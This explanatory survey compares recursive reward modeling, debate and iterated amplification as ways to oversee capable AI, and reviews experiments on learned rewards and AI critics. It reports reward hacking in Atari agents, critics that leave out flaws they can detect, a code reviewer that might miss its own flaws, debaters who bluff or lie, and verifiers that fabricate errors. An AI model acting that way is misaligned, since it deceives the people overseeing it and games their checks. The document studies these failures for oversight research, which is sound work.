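A proof, the most ambitious kind of certificate, shows that a system meets some specification, such as never interfering with its off switch. If nobody can write the specification down, another learned model has to supply it, and the proof is then only as good as that model. In 2018, researchers had verified properties of neural networks with just over a million parameters, and Leike and colleagues thought it might soon be possible to verify practical agents. Language models have since grown to hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

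### Users who may not be safe

In the discussion of *New safety research agenda*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, questioned the scheme's reliance on the user because people are known to be safe only in a narrow range of circumstances. A very capable agent might change the user's surroundings so much that the user's judgment no longer worked properly, and the agent would keep learning from that judgment. Wei Dai thought this might count as a form of reward hacking, but he could not find the problem mentioned in the paper.

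Leike replied that the problem was obviously important and that people at DeepMind were thinking about it. Anyone who trains an AI system on human judgment has to be confident that the person is aligned too, or at least notices when their judgment is unreliable and asks for help. But he considered this outside the scope of the paper, which dealt only with aligning one agent to one user because the DeepMind team thought that was the hardest technical part.

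Wei Dai did not accept this division. He argued that the problem arises even with one agent and one user, and that alignment between them can't be properly defined without solving it. He imagined a user that is itself an AI system, whose preferences make sense in familiar situations but are partly random elsewhere. A second agent tries to satisfy these preferences and ends up in a situation where they are random. By a simple definition, the agent is aligned because it did what the user preferred, but many people would find that unacceptable.

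He could see a case for assuming a safe user at first, since solving this easier problem might produce tools for the full one. But he wrote that researchers who do this should say clearly which problems remain, so that alignment doesn't look easier than it is. His objection is stronger for the recursive scheme because the helpers choose much of what the user sees, so a user who can no longer judge well may have little chance of noticing.

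## Tests of learned rewards: Atari games, book summaries and trained critics

In 2018, Leike and colleagues reported no experiment on the recursive step. The novel and the research paper were hypothetical examples, and the evidence they cited came from plain reward modeling. Researchers have since tested parts of the scheme, mostly with language models. Most of these tests cover a single step, in which one model helps a person judge another model's work.

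### Nine Atari games

The most detailed evidence available in 2018 came from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), in which researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. In the 2017 experiment, agents had learned only from people's comparisons of short clips. This works badly when random play rarely produces anything worth rewarding, because the clips then give people little to choose between. Ibarz and colleagues therefore added demonstrations by an expert game tester. The agent first learned to imitate the expert and then trained on a reward model, which learned from up to 6,800 comparisons while the agent played.

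In most runs a program made the comparisons, using the true score. This let the researchers run many experiments and tell the reward model's mistakes apart from people's. The table compares the expert's average score with the scores of two agents that both had the demonstrations, one trained on the learned reward and the other on the true score.

| Game | Expert | Learned reward | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
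| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Agents trained on the learned reward scored lower than agents trained on the game score in seven of the nine games. But the comparison was uneven, because the reward model had feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience, while the other agents received the score at every step. Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye.

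A comparison records which of two clips is better but not by how much, so 10 points against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100. This was a problem in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and picks up divers, who are worth a lot of points once they reach the surface. The reward model did not learn how much more the divers were worth than the enemies, and the agent stayed underwater and kept shooting.

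Human contractors did about as well as the program in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. They mislabeled 5% to 10% of the clips, and they also taught the agent to pursue goals other than the score. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalized the agent for dying, which the game does not do, and the agent became passive. The clips were under two seconds long and came from simple games, so the difficulty of judging them does not explain the errors.

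### When the reward model stops learning

Ibarz and colleagues also took the reward model from the best run of each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than an agent trained alongside its reward model, even though having a fully trained reward model from the start should have made learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the reward model's estimate of the agent's performance kept rising while the agent's real score collapsed, because the agent had found loopholes in the reward model.

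Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when feedback had stopped, which supports Leike and colleagues' suggestion of training all the agents in a recursive chain together. If people finished training a helper and then used it unchanged to judge the next agent, that agent could exploit the helper's mistakes in the same way. Continued feedback works in Atari because anyone can see that a player has stopped making progress, but the recursive scheme is meant for tasks where people may not be able to see this.

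### Summaries of whole books

The closest early test of the recursion came from OpenAI, where Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained models to summarize novels. They used two sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The people they paid to judge summaries needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it, so collecting thousands of judgments on whole books was out of the question. Instead, they split the task:

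1. A program cut the book into about 200 passages, and the model summarized each one.
2. The program joined 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarized the result.
3. The model repeated this on the new summaries until a single summary covered the whole book, usually after three rounds of joining.

For each kind of task, people first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries to provide data for reward modeling. Each judgment took less than a fiftieth of the time needed for a whole book, because the person read only the passage or the lower-level summaries.

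Wu and colleagues tested the models on 40 popular books from 2020, which the models had not seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and more than 15% received a 5. Some human summaries received the same ratings, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than people's.

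Whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries at any single level, because errors at each level carried over to the next. For a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for a character's hand, the model reported a marriage proposal, although the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request was for a dance. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Wu and colleagues also worried that summaries would miss themes that build up from small hints, such as growing resentment between two characters, because each hint may be too minor to include in a chapter summary.

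Training on the higher levels was disappointing. A model trained only on the first group of passages and their joint summary did about as well as one trained on the whole tree. The last large model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the researchers could not explain why. They found that people agreed less about which summary was better when they were given incoherent material. Bad summaries at one level therefore made the training signal worse at the next, which is the accumulation of errors that Leike and colleagues had asked about. Further training on the passages also generally improved the summaries one level up.

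Wu and colleagues describe their method as a form of recursive reward modeling, if the lower-level summaries count as help for the person judging the higher ones. The method does test several levels of learned help, but people judged whether each summary was faithful to the summaries below it, not to the book. If a chapter summary left out a murder, the final summary was not marked down for leaving it out too. The researchers would have preferred people to judge each summary against the original text, with the lower-level summaries as an aid, but their models could not take in enough text at once.

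A small side experiment suggests that a helper should be told what its report is for. For each of 100 questions about books and films, the researchers included the question in the instructions at every level of the tree. The final text contained a correct answer 29 times, compared with 10 times for ordinary summaries. This method requires a new tree for every question, which takes a lot of computation.

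### Critics for summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained the same OpenAI models to summarize one aspect of a text and to point out flaws in such summaries, which readers would otherwise have to notice themselves. For instance, one summary described a story as taking place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

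Evaluators listed the flaws in summaries written by the model, by people doing their best, and by people who had hidden a flaw on purpose. Those who also saw eight critiques from the model found about 50% more flaws in about the same time. In the model's summaries, evaluators found something to criticize 78% of the time with the critiques, compared with 54% without them.

Some of the additional flaws might not have been real, since an evaluator who sees eight critiques may accept bad ones. But the hidden flaws were known to be real, and evaluators found them 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The people who had written the misleading summaries considered 71% of the assisted critiques valid and 73% of the unassisted ones, so the help did not noticeably lower the quality of the critiques.

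Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model points out all the flaws it can recognize. They had a model write two answers, then compared two ways of picking the better one. In the first, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, without naming the flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, and a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. If the model could put everything it recognized into words, the critiques should have been about as useful as the estimates. For summaries, the estimates picked better answers than the critiques did, and this gap was as large for larger models as for smaller ones. The estimates also did better on a logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension.

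Flaws that the model detects but leaves out of its critiques may not explain the whole gap in summaries. Its estimates could also rely on clues such as writing style, which indicate the likely quality of an answer without identifying any error. Either way, a person who sees only the critiques has less information than the model. A similar problem had arisen in OpenAI's physics debates, where human experts could often tell that an argument was wrong but couldn't explain why.

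This was only one step of help, and nobody trained a new summarizer on the assisted judgments. The task was also easy enough for people to do alone in about ten minutes. Saunders and colleagues doubted that every hard task has an assistance task that is simpler. For example, a question about climate policy may depend on economic forecasts, which may in turn depend on predictions about the climate. The help would then be circular and never become easier to judge.

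### Critics for computer code

OpenAI next tested critics on work that its contractors were already judging to train ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on computer code. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only from a folder called "safedir", so it checked whether the file's location started with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that a user could get around the check with another folder whose name also began with "safedir".

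A critic is hard to train when people can't tell whether it has missed something, so the researchers paid contractors to put subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors could test the bugs on a critic, and were asked for bugs that it missed at least one time in three. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good critique had to mention. CriticGPT learned from these rankings by reward modeling. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

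Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, and more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. But CriticGPT flagged trivial or nonexistent problems much more often than people did. Longer critiques included more real bugs but more false alarms.

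McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second person gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the examples. The difference overstates how much the critiques affected the ratings, because the 24% covers only examples the critic flagged, which were probably worse to begin with. Even so, the critic was useful for finding examples that needed another review.

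McAleese and colleagues did not train a code-writing model on the assisted judgments to see whether they lead to better code, because they considered the comparison too expensive. They warned that critics could introduce consistent biases into the training data. They called critique "only the first step of recursive reward modeling" and did not know when a second step would be worthwhile.

OpenAI has since put a more capable code reviewer into everyday use. It can search the whole project and run the code, whereas CriticGPT saw only a short piece. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments.

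The reviewer is deliberately less thorough than it could be, because programmers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues want it to make the comments with the highest expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a reviewer's comment has an 80% chance of being right, takes five minutes to check and wastes another ten minutes if it is wrong. If it would prevent an hour of repairs, its expected value is 48 − 5 − 2 = 41 minutes. If it would save only one minute, its expected value is about −6 minutes, and the reviewer should say nothing. Priorities differ in training, where a missed bug teaches the model bad habits and false alarms waste nobody's time. Trębacz and colleagues therefore keep the checks used in training separate from the reviewer that people see.

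The reviewer and the code writer are the same underlying model, so the model could learn to write code whose flaws it fails to detect. Trębacz and colleagues have no direct way to measure this. Programmers acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by the model and 53% of those on human code, which the researchers take as a sign that the reviewer still works. However, when they gave the reviewer less time to think, its ability to find known bugs fell faster on the model's code than on people's.

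### What people add to the verdict

If a critic finds more bugs than a person, it is unclear whether the person should make the final judgment. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that the results of assisted evaluation are "promising but mixed", and that people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. This holds for the number of serious problems they covered, but people also removed many of the false complaints. For a given number of false complaints, the teams therefore covered more real problems than the critic did alone. People added new criticism less often than they rejected bad criticism.

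That contribution depends on people judging the critique independently. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial that resembles Leike and colleagues' example of a helper that reviews research papers. Four people rated a paper submitted to a machine learning conference, using the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four may have agreed because the critique drew attention to what mattered, or because they all simply followed it. If they followed it, collecting four ratings is little better than collecting one, and a reward model trained on them would learn the critic's opinion. One paper is far too few to tell which explanation is correct.

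### Judging the critics

The recursive scheme needs people to judge the helpers as well. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, and whether judging a critique of a critique is easier still. Each of their 32 participants had a university degree and answered multiple-choice exam questions at different stages. Some answered alone. Others saw two people's answers before giving their own, or also saw two critiques of those answers, and so on. In further tests, Qwen models of two sizes, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote the answers and critiques, and the questions were harder. The table gives the percentage of questions that people answered correctly:

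| Material from | Alone | After seeing answers | After seeing critiques | After seeing critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, English | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| People, mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| Smaller model, English | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| Smaller model, mathematics | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Larger model, mathematics | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |

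Accuracy rose with every level when people had written the material. But each level also uses the work of more people, and a majority vote among them might have done as well. Wen and colleagues tested this by comparing people who saw critiques with a vote among people who saw only answers, keeping total effort about equal. Across five subjects, the critiques added between zero and four percentage points. With 64 questions per subject, the largest gain was fewer than three questions.

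With AI-written material, accuracy fell at the last level in all three cases in the table, by one to three questions. These drops are too small to show that deeper recursion hurts, but they give no reason to expect steady gains from it. The experiment tests recursive evaluation without training, so it leaves out the pressure that training puts on an agent to find arguments that fool its judge.

Mathematicians and AI developers have gone a step further by training one critic on the verdicts of another. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses a verifier that examines a proof and predicts its score. Rewarding only the correct score would let the verifier guess that a proof is bad and invent an error to justify the guess. Mathematical experts therefore rated the verifier's explanations, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict their ratings. The verifier's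 reward then became a product of three numbers:

reward = correct format × accuracy of the score × quality of the explanation.

The reward is the product of these numbers, so a correct score with a worthless explanation earns nothing. The average quality of the explanations, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the verifier was trained to raise those ratings, some of the gain may come from explanations that are rated higher without being better.

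This is a working chain of two learned evaluators, so it is closer to the recursion than CriticGPT is. In the 2018 scheme, Leike and colleagues wanted A₁ to help a person judge A₂, but the meta-verifier learns from the experts' unaided ratings and then replaces the person. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a similar chain outside mathematics. It turns people's written critiques into general criteria. On examples that come with only a final verdict, a "Meta-Critic" uses these criteria to reward a reward model for good explanations. The resulting reward models did better on seven standard tests.

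*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also trains a proof verifier with a meta-verifier, but the meta-verifier can compare each explanation with an expert's assessment of the proof. The finished verifier checks every proof eight times and rejects it if any check raises an objection. If each check had a 30% chance of finding a subtle error and the chances were independent, eight checks would find it about 94% of the time. The same rule also rejects more correct proofs. A verifier that wrongly objects to 2% of correct proofs in a single check would reject about 15% of them after eight. The system still substantially outperformed GPT-5.5, a much more general model from OpenAI, on proofs it had not seen.

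Recursive reward modeling also requires a weaker helper to be able to improve a stronger agent. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticizes a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model revises them. Training uses a critique only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct. This filter removes misleading advice, but it requires a way to check the final answer, which nobody has for tasks beyond human scale.

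## How the three proposals compare

The three proposals give the human supervisor different work, which is easier to see with a single example. Suppose a company wants to know whether a two-million-line program leaks user data. At ten seconds a line, one person would need more than 5,500 hours to read it, and could still miss a leak that depends on two distant parts of the code.

### One program, three schemes

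Suppose the program does leak. When it crashes, it sends an outside firm a report that includes part of its memory, which may contain the user's last message. A filter is supposed to remove such text, but the program skips the filter when a report is very long.

With iterated amplification, a person asks several copies of the model X which parts of the program send data out, what data reaches those parts, and whether any of it comes from users. X learned to answer such questions in earlier rounds, when the person split them into smaller ones, such as whether a certain line copies a message into a file. The person combines the answers into a verdict, and X is then trained to give that verdict directly. The verdict can be wrong even if X answers every question correctly, because the person may leave out a question that matters. For example, they might ask about network connections and saved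 files but never about crashes.

With debate, Alice says that the program leaks user data and Bob says that it doesn't. Without being told where to look, Alice claims that crash reports contain users' messages. Bob replies that a filter removes the messages. Alice then points to the line of code that skips the filter, and the judge only has to understand that line.

If the program were safe, Bob would have to rebut whatever leak Alice named, but she could not keep naming new ones. Irving and colleagues describe a similar debate about a proof thousands of pages long. An agent that rejects the proof has to identify the first mistake, and it loses if its opponent shows that this step is sound.

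Bob may also be able to bluff. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, a reader pointed out that one agent could run a long computation before the debate and then lie about the result. Bob could claim that he spent a week tracing every path by which data leaves the program and found nothing. If Alice had not found the leak herself, she could not show that he was lying.

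With recursive reward modeling, the company trains an agent to audit the program and report any leaks. The agent can search in any way, because the user judges only the report. One helper runs the program with made-up user data to check whether the reported leaks are real. Another lists the ways data can leave the program and marks those the report does not cover. The user rates the report with the helpers' assistance, and a reward model learns to predict the ratings. If no helper looks for omissions, the agent may learn to report a few obvious leaks and stop.

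The company could use the same method to train an agent to repair the leaks. Debate can also train agents that take actions, but Irving and colleagues would hold a separate debate for each action.

| | Iterated amplification | Debate | Recursive reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raises the subquestions | A person, and later a model that imitates the person | The debaters, by attacking each other's claims | The user, who decides what the helpers should check |
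| What the person does | Splits questions and combines the answers | Reads a short exchange and picks the winner | Rates results with the help of other agents |
| What developers train, and how | A model that answers questions, by supervised learning on the team's answers | Two debaters, usually copies of one model, by self-play | An agent, by reinforcement learning on a reward model; its helpers, in the same way |
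| What must be true of people | They can split hard questions into easier ones | They judge well enough that refuting a lie is easier than defending it | They can judge results more easily than produce them, and know what to check |
| How it can fail | The person misses an important subquestion, or errors build up over the rounds | The judge is biased, or neither debater can find the flaw in a false argument | The checks leave something out, the agent finds a loophole in the reward model, or a helper's errors mislead the next agent |

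### Why debate and amplification are close to equivalent

Irving and colleagues expected debate and amplification to have similar capabilities, at least in theory, because each resembles one of two equivalent definitions of PSPACE, the class of problems a debate can settle before a perfect judge. Debate resembles the definition based on adversarial games, which covers the problems that a game of polynomial length can settle. Amplification resembles the definition based on recursion, which covers the problems that a program can solve by calling itself to polynomial depth.

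One can turn an amplification tree into a debate. Alice states her answers to the main question and its subquestions. Bob then disputes one of these answers and Alice has to break it down, as in the prime-counting example, so the debate follows a single branch of the tree to the bottom.

One can also turn a debate into an amplification tree. To find out whether Alice wins, a person asks whether she wins after each statement she could make. Each of these questions splits into further questions about whether she still wins after each reply Bob could make, and so on until the debate ends.

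The parts of amplification and debate also correspond. Irving and colleagues describe amplification as three modules: an Answerer, a Questioner that proposes subquestions, and a Checker that combines the subanswers. In the amplification paper, a single model that imitates the person serves as both Questioner and Checker. The Answerer corresponds to one debater and the Checker to the judge. The Questioner corresponds to the other debater, but it learns to ask what a person would ask, while a debater learns to raise whatever objection wins. So debate has two powerful agents and one stand-in for a person, while in amplification only the Answerer is a powerful agent and the other two modules stand in for a person.

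Small changes would bring the schemes closer together. Developers could train the Questioner to expose inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers, which would add self-play to amplification. They could also train debaters on statements written by people. In the LessWrong discussion, one of Irving's co-authors described a version of amplification that uses reinforcement learning. The model gives two answers to a question. A person asks it subquestions and then picks the better answer, and the model learns to give answers that people pick.

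The main remaining difference is what the subanswers are for. Suppose the person asks whether the filter removes all messages from crash reports. In amplification, the model tries to give the answer a person would pick if this were the main question. In debate, Bob has to give an answer that supports his claim that the program is safe.

### When the person can't find the right question

Debate has an advantage when useful subquestions are too hard for a person to find. It assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie in front of a human judge, whereas standard amplification assumes that lying is harder than exposing a lie with questions a person would think of. For example, someone checking a program with tens of thousands of functions for a leak could ask an enormous number of questions, of which perhaps only one or two would reveal it.

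For the same reason, debates can be shorter. In the vacation example, two statements are enough if the judge can compare any two places. A person using amplification would have to split the list of places in half, find the best in each half and compare the two. Ten rounds of halving reduce 1,000 places to one, and a million places would take 20 rounds.

Irving's co-author gave a related reason for preferring debate, which had been the co-author's main argument for it in 2015. If an error lies deep in an amplification tree, training may never reach the question that contains it. If one of a million questions at the bottom contains an error, training on a random thousand would have about a 0.1% chance of including it. A debater who knows about the error can steer the debate straight to it.

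Amplification could gain these advantages if developers trained the Questioner to compete with the Answerer. They would then give up pure imitation, the feature that makes amplification seem less adversarial than debate. Irving wrote that neither he nor Christiano wanted to rely much on that feature. He explained that a person can reproduce reinforcement learning inside an amplification tree by asking the model for two solutions, adding a random one and choosing the best of the three. Training the model on that choice and repeating the process many times amounts to a search for whatever the person rates highest, with the same risk that the winning solution only looks good.

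The reader who raised the problem of private computations also worried about how short debates would affect agents that write software. A good design may take a long explanation, so agents limited to brief arguments might favor qualities that are easy to argue for, such as speed and small size. Irving agreed that debate would favor answers that a short debate can settle, but said one could also call this a bias towards answers that people can be confident of. He cared about whether the agents would give misleading answers or only less precise ones, including "I don't know."

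### Was recursive reward modeling new?

How recursive reward modeling related to the other two proposals was less clear, even to the people who proposed it. In the comments on *New safety research agenda* in November 2018, Wei Dai asked whether the scheme was a subset of Christiano's agenda, since Christiano had already written about applying reward modeling recursively. Dai was happy that Christiano's approach would get more resources, but disappointed that DeepMind did not seem to have a more promising one, or at least one that might succeed where Christiano's failed.

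Leike answered that he was not entirely sure. When his team developed the scheme, they understood amplification as something quite different, which their paper calls imitating expert reasoning. Their example is the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert would ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each one eats in a year and how long pineapples stay in storage. With six million people, two pineapples each and one week in storage, the answer is about 230,000. A model could learn to ask the same questions and combine the answers in the same way.

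Recursive reward modeling doesn't require the agent to reason like the expert. The user only has to judge whether the estimate is good, and can choose to comment on the reasoning. Leike and colleagues thought that imitating experts would make agents easier to understand and trust. Whether imitation could compete on cost would depend on how well the experts reason and how much easier it is to judge results than to produce them.

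By the time of the exchange, Leike had come to see amplification as a much broader idea. He listed debate, recursive reward modeling and AlphaGo as instances, and said it was not obvious to him what would fall outside it. He passed Wei Dai's question on to Christiano.

Christiano described iterated amplification as a general framework that covers any way of amplifying an agent and distilling the result into a new one. Recursive reward modeling fits this description because earlier agents improve the user's judgment, and reward modeling uses that judgment to train the next agent. As he understood it, DeepMind had arrived at recursive reward modeling "mostly independently".

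Paul Christiano introduced the iterated amplification framework mainly as a tool for analysis and didn't mean to claim credit for every method that fits it. He expected people to train systems this way even if they never read his work, and pointed out that AlphaGo Zero and Expert Iteration had appeared at about the same time. He hoped he had not made it harder for others to get credit for their ideas.

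Wei Dai also wrote that either he was missing something or the DeepMind team had not read Christiano's earlier post. Leike did not say in the discussion whether they had. On this evidence, the recursive step was not new in 2018, even if DeepMind developed it independently. Leike and colleagues present their paper as building on earlier work and say that it adds much more detail, especially about the challenges and possible remedies.

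Researchers still group the schemes in more than one way. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) treats debate as an adversarial method and groups amplification and recursive reward modeling as ways to split hard evaluations into simpler ones. Wen and colleagues also place recursive reward modeling under task decomposition. They compare debate to depth-first search, which follows one branch to the end, and decomposition to breadth-first search, which checks every branch at one level before going deeper.

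Recursive reward modeling has features of both amplification and debate. A user who assigns separate helpers to check a chip's speed and heat is splitting up the evaluation, as in amplification. If one agent proposes a plan and another names its largest weakness, the two are opponents, as in debate. Leike acknowledged the similarity to debate but saw several differences, including that the user's judgment need not be a simple yes or no and that the agents can do more than write text.

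### Whether the schemes would fail together

Christiano told Leike that debate does not seem at first to fit his definition of iterated amplification. But he and Irving believed the two were nearly equivalent, in the sense that "probably either they will both work or neither will." This made them somewhat more optimistic about their research, because both schemes led to very similar questions.

If the proposals are closely connected, one is less useful as a backup when another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate this with ten safety methods that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the methods always fail together, the chance is still 10%, so nine of them add nothing. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that different alignment methods share many ways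 of failing.

They do not treat debate and amplification as the same method, however. They consider the person's direct role in splitting the task central to amplification, which makes it "qualitatively different" from debate. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had explained in 2020 why this role matters, in the comments on Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. He distinguished two versions of the factored cognition hypothesis, which Ought had tested:

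- In the strong version, a person can either answer a question correctly or split it into subquestions and combine their answers correctly.
- In the weak version, some tree of subquestions leads to the right answer, and a person can check every step of it once somebody else has found it.

Amplification needs the strong version because a person demonstrates how to split the task. Debate needs only the weak version, but the debaters must be capable enough to find the tree. In the leaking program, a person who would never think of the filter can still check the line that skips it, so debate can succeed where standard amplification fails, as long as Alice finds that line. Shah noted that a person might in principle get from the weak version to the strong one by searching all possible trees, though this depends on how much computation one allows.

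Both schemes fail if no chain of steps that a person can check leads to the answer. They may also fail if such a chain exists but is too hard for the AI systems to find.

### Hubinger's ranking by complexity class

Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, compared the schemes more systematically in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He used four criteria: whether the training goal is the right one, whether the trained model pursues it, whether training costs too much compared with other methods, and whether the resulting system is capable enough to compete. Most earlier work had covered one proposal at a time or had focused mainly on the training goal.

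In a separate analysis, he extended the complexity argument from the debate paper to other schemes. He assumed a person who can do any polynomial-time computation and a perfectly trained model, and asked which problems the person could then trust the model to solve. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, from July 2020, corrects his first list and includes these results:

| Class | Problems in it | Scheme |
|---|---|---|
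| PSPACE | Those a program can solve with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Those a program can solve in exponential time | Amplification with questions and answers of limited length; recursive reward modeling |
| NEXP | Those whose solutions a program can check in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | All those a program can solve, however long it takes | Amplification in which people can refer to texts of any length |

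Each class contains the ones above it, so amplification seems more powerful than plain debate. But the results are only lower bounds, and the difference comes from how long the chains of questions can be. Irving and colleagues compared debates of polynomial length with recursion of polynomial depth, whereas Hubinger set no such limit on amplification.

Suppose a program runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps. A person can work out its state at any step by asking a few questions about the step before. Each question is short, because even a step number that large has only about 100 binary digits. But the chain of questions may have 2¹⁰⁰ levels, and the model has to answer correctly at every one. If a debate could last 2¹⁰⁰ rounds, two debaters could follow the same chain, with Alice describing the previous step and Bob disputing part of her description. The ranking therefore doesn't refute the near-equivalence.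 It also assumes a perfection that no real training process could achieve.

### Demski's case for debate without decomposition

Demski, who also worked at MIRI, doubted that debate should depend on splitting problems. The PSPACE argument requires a judge to accept a claim about a huge computation unless the other debater refutes it, which makes sense only if at least one debater is honest. Demski preferred a judge who assesses each claim on its merits. Such a judge can use debate to correct mistakes in judgment but may not be able to settle problems much harder than those in NP, whose solutions are easy to check.

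Demski's argument starts from a hypothesis by Stuart Armstrong, another safety researcher, that if an option is terrible, someone can explain to a person why. Demski called such an explanation a defeater. Since AI systems could also invent convincing but false objections, he also assumed that every bad argument has a defeater. Debaters could then expose bad proposals and bad objections without breaking the original question into parts.

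He also changed the scoring. A debater gains one point for an objection that convinces the judge, and the opponent loses two. In his example, a person finds $100 and asks what to do with it. One debater suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests buying donuts for colleagues instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts. The second concedes. Each debater has won one exchange and lost one, so both end with −1.

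The larger penalty is meant to make debaters concede when they have no honest reply. If an objection earned one point and a refutation took away only one, a losing debater might as well lie, since the debate could end before the opponent answered. With a penalty of two, objecting raises a debater's expected score only if the chance of a successful reply is below 50%.

Shah pointed out that this also creates a problem. If honest objections often have convincing but dishonest replies, the second debater may concede to a liar to avoid losing more points. In the worst case, every argument, honest or not, has a reply that convinces the judge. No scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts could then make honesty the only winning strategy, because the judge would have no way to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones.

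Demski conceded that his scoring helped only under strange assumptions that made debate look doomed anyway. Shah had first claimed that these assumptions implied the weak version of the hypothesis, but he conceded that they did not seem to imply even that. Demski still thought that honest objections might be easier to find than dishonest ones. If so, training could produce honest debaters even if perfect players would have no reason to be honest.

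## What the authors expected of future systems, and what has happened

Experiments can help settle whether honest debaters have the advantage, and Christiano thought the first results were near. In October 2018 he told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that OpenAI was trying to build a system that did something interesting with debate, and that anyone who wanted a convincing example should come back in about six months. Debates between language models did not clearly help people find the right answers until more than five years later.

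### The timetable

Irving and colleagues thought the language models of May 2018 were not good enough for debate, but they wanted to try it in ordinary language with human judges as soon as possible. In March 2019 Irving told the Future of Life Institute how his team could build up to debate gradually. They had started with a model that answers a question and a person who judges the answer, which he called a debate of zero or one steps. Next they would add a single counterargument. One language model could write both texts if training rewarded it first for a good answer and then for refuting that answer. Irving thought even a critic that only pointed to the weakest phrase might help. He did not know whether ordinary language modeling would be enough, or whether the debaters would need a tree search like AlphaGo Zero's.

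OpenAI reached the stage of one counterargument with its trained critics for summaries and computer code, in 2022 and 2024.

Christiano told 80,000 Hours that debate faced three kinds of obstacles. First, it was a hard engineering problem because every verdict from a human judge is expensive, so developers would have to rely on models of the judge. Second, AI systems were barely capable of an interesting debate. Third, he thought developers might be able to train a powerful AI this way fairly soon, but would find it harder to learn whether they should. Language models have since removed much of the second obstacle, and most of the later experiments address the third.

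Leike gave no date for starting recursive reward modeling, but he told the Future of Life Institute in December 2019 that a good time would be when researchers had done many tasks with plain reward modeling and were running out of tasks they could judge directly.

All three proposals were bets that the machine learning techniques of 2018 would lead to much more capable systems. Christiano used the term "prosaic AI" for powerful AI that people might build by scaling up existing techniques, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He thought there was somewhat less than a 50% chance that the enthusiasm of 2018 would keep growing until someone built human-level AI. He also estimated about a 15% chance that human labor would be obsolete within ten years, by October 2028, and about a 35% chance within twenty. The bet on existing techniques has held up so far, since today's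 language models are still large neural networks trained by gradually adjusting their parameters.

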